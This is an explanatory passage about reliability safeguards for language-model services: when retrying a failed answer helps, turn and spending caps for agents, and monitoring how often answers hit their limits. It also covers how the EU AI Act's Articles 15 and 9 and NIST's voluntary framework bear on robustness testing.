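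After stopping an answer, the service can try again, perhaps with another model or different sampling settings, as Cardoso and colleagues suggest. Retrying works well for random failures. If 1% of attempts fail independently, only one request in 10,000 fails twice. It helps much less when the input causes the failure. If a message fails 75% of the time, a second identical attempt still leaves 56% of the users who send it with a bad answer, and the service has paid for both attempts. A short fixed reply asking the user to describe the problem would then be cheaper and more useful.

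Agents also need a limit on the whole task. Two copies of Claude exchanging emojis would never reach the limit for one answer, but a cap on the number of turns or total spending would stop them. The company can also track the daily share of answers that hit the limit. If about 100 of 100,000 daily requests (0.1%) normally do, the number would usually vary by chance between 80 and 120. A sudden rise to 200 would justify an investigation, which is much easier if the logs include the input, model version, provider and reason for stopping.

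### Legal duties and standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for such tests. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. This seems to cover a damaged file pasted by a user. The article also calls for measures against inputs designed to make a model go wrong. It does not list test messages or set a maximum failure rate.

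The duty falls mainly on providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or put it on the market under their own name. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and safety components in regulated products, but normally not an ordinary help-desk assistant. The EU has postponed the duty. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

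Article 9 of the same law also requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and probability thresholds set in advance. Providers may choose the thresholds, as long as these suit the system's purpose. A company that chose "fewer than 1% of damaged messages lead to a runaway answer" as one of its thresholds would need something like the 299 clean runs.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, including adversarial testing, but these concern systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm. Anthropic also describes its compliance framework for the EU's code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act as a set of procedures for systemic risk. A chatbot writing a story in response to three dashes is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology asks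 organisations, in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable and to document where its results may not generalise. The framework does not specify any odd inputs to test.
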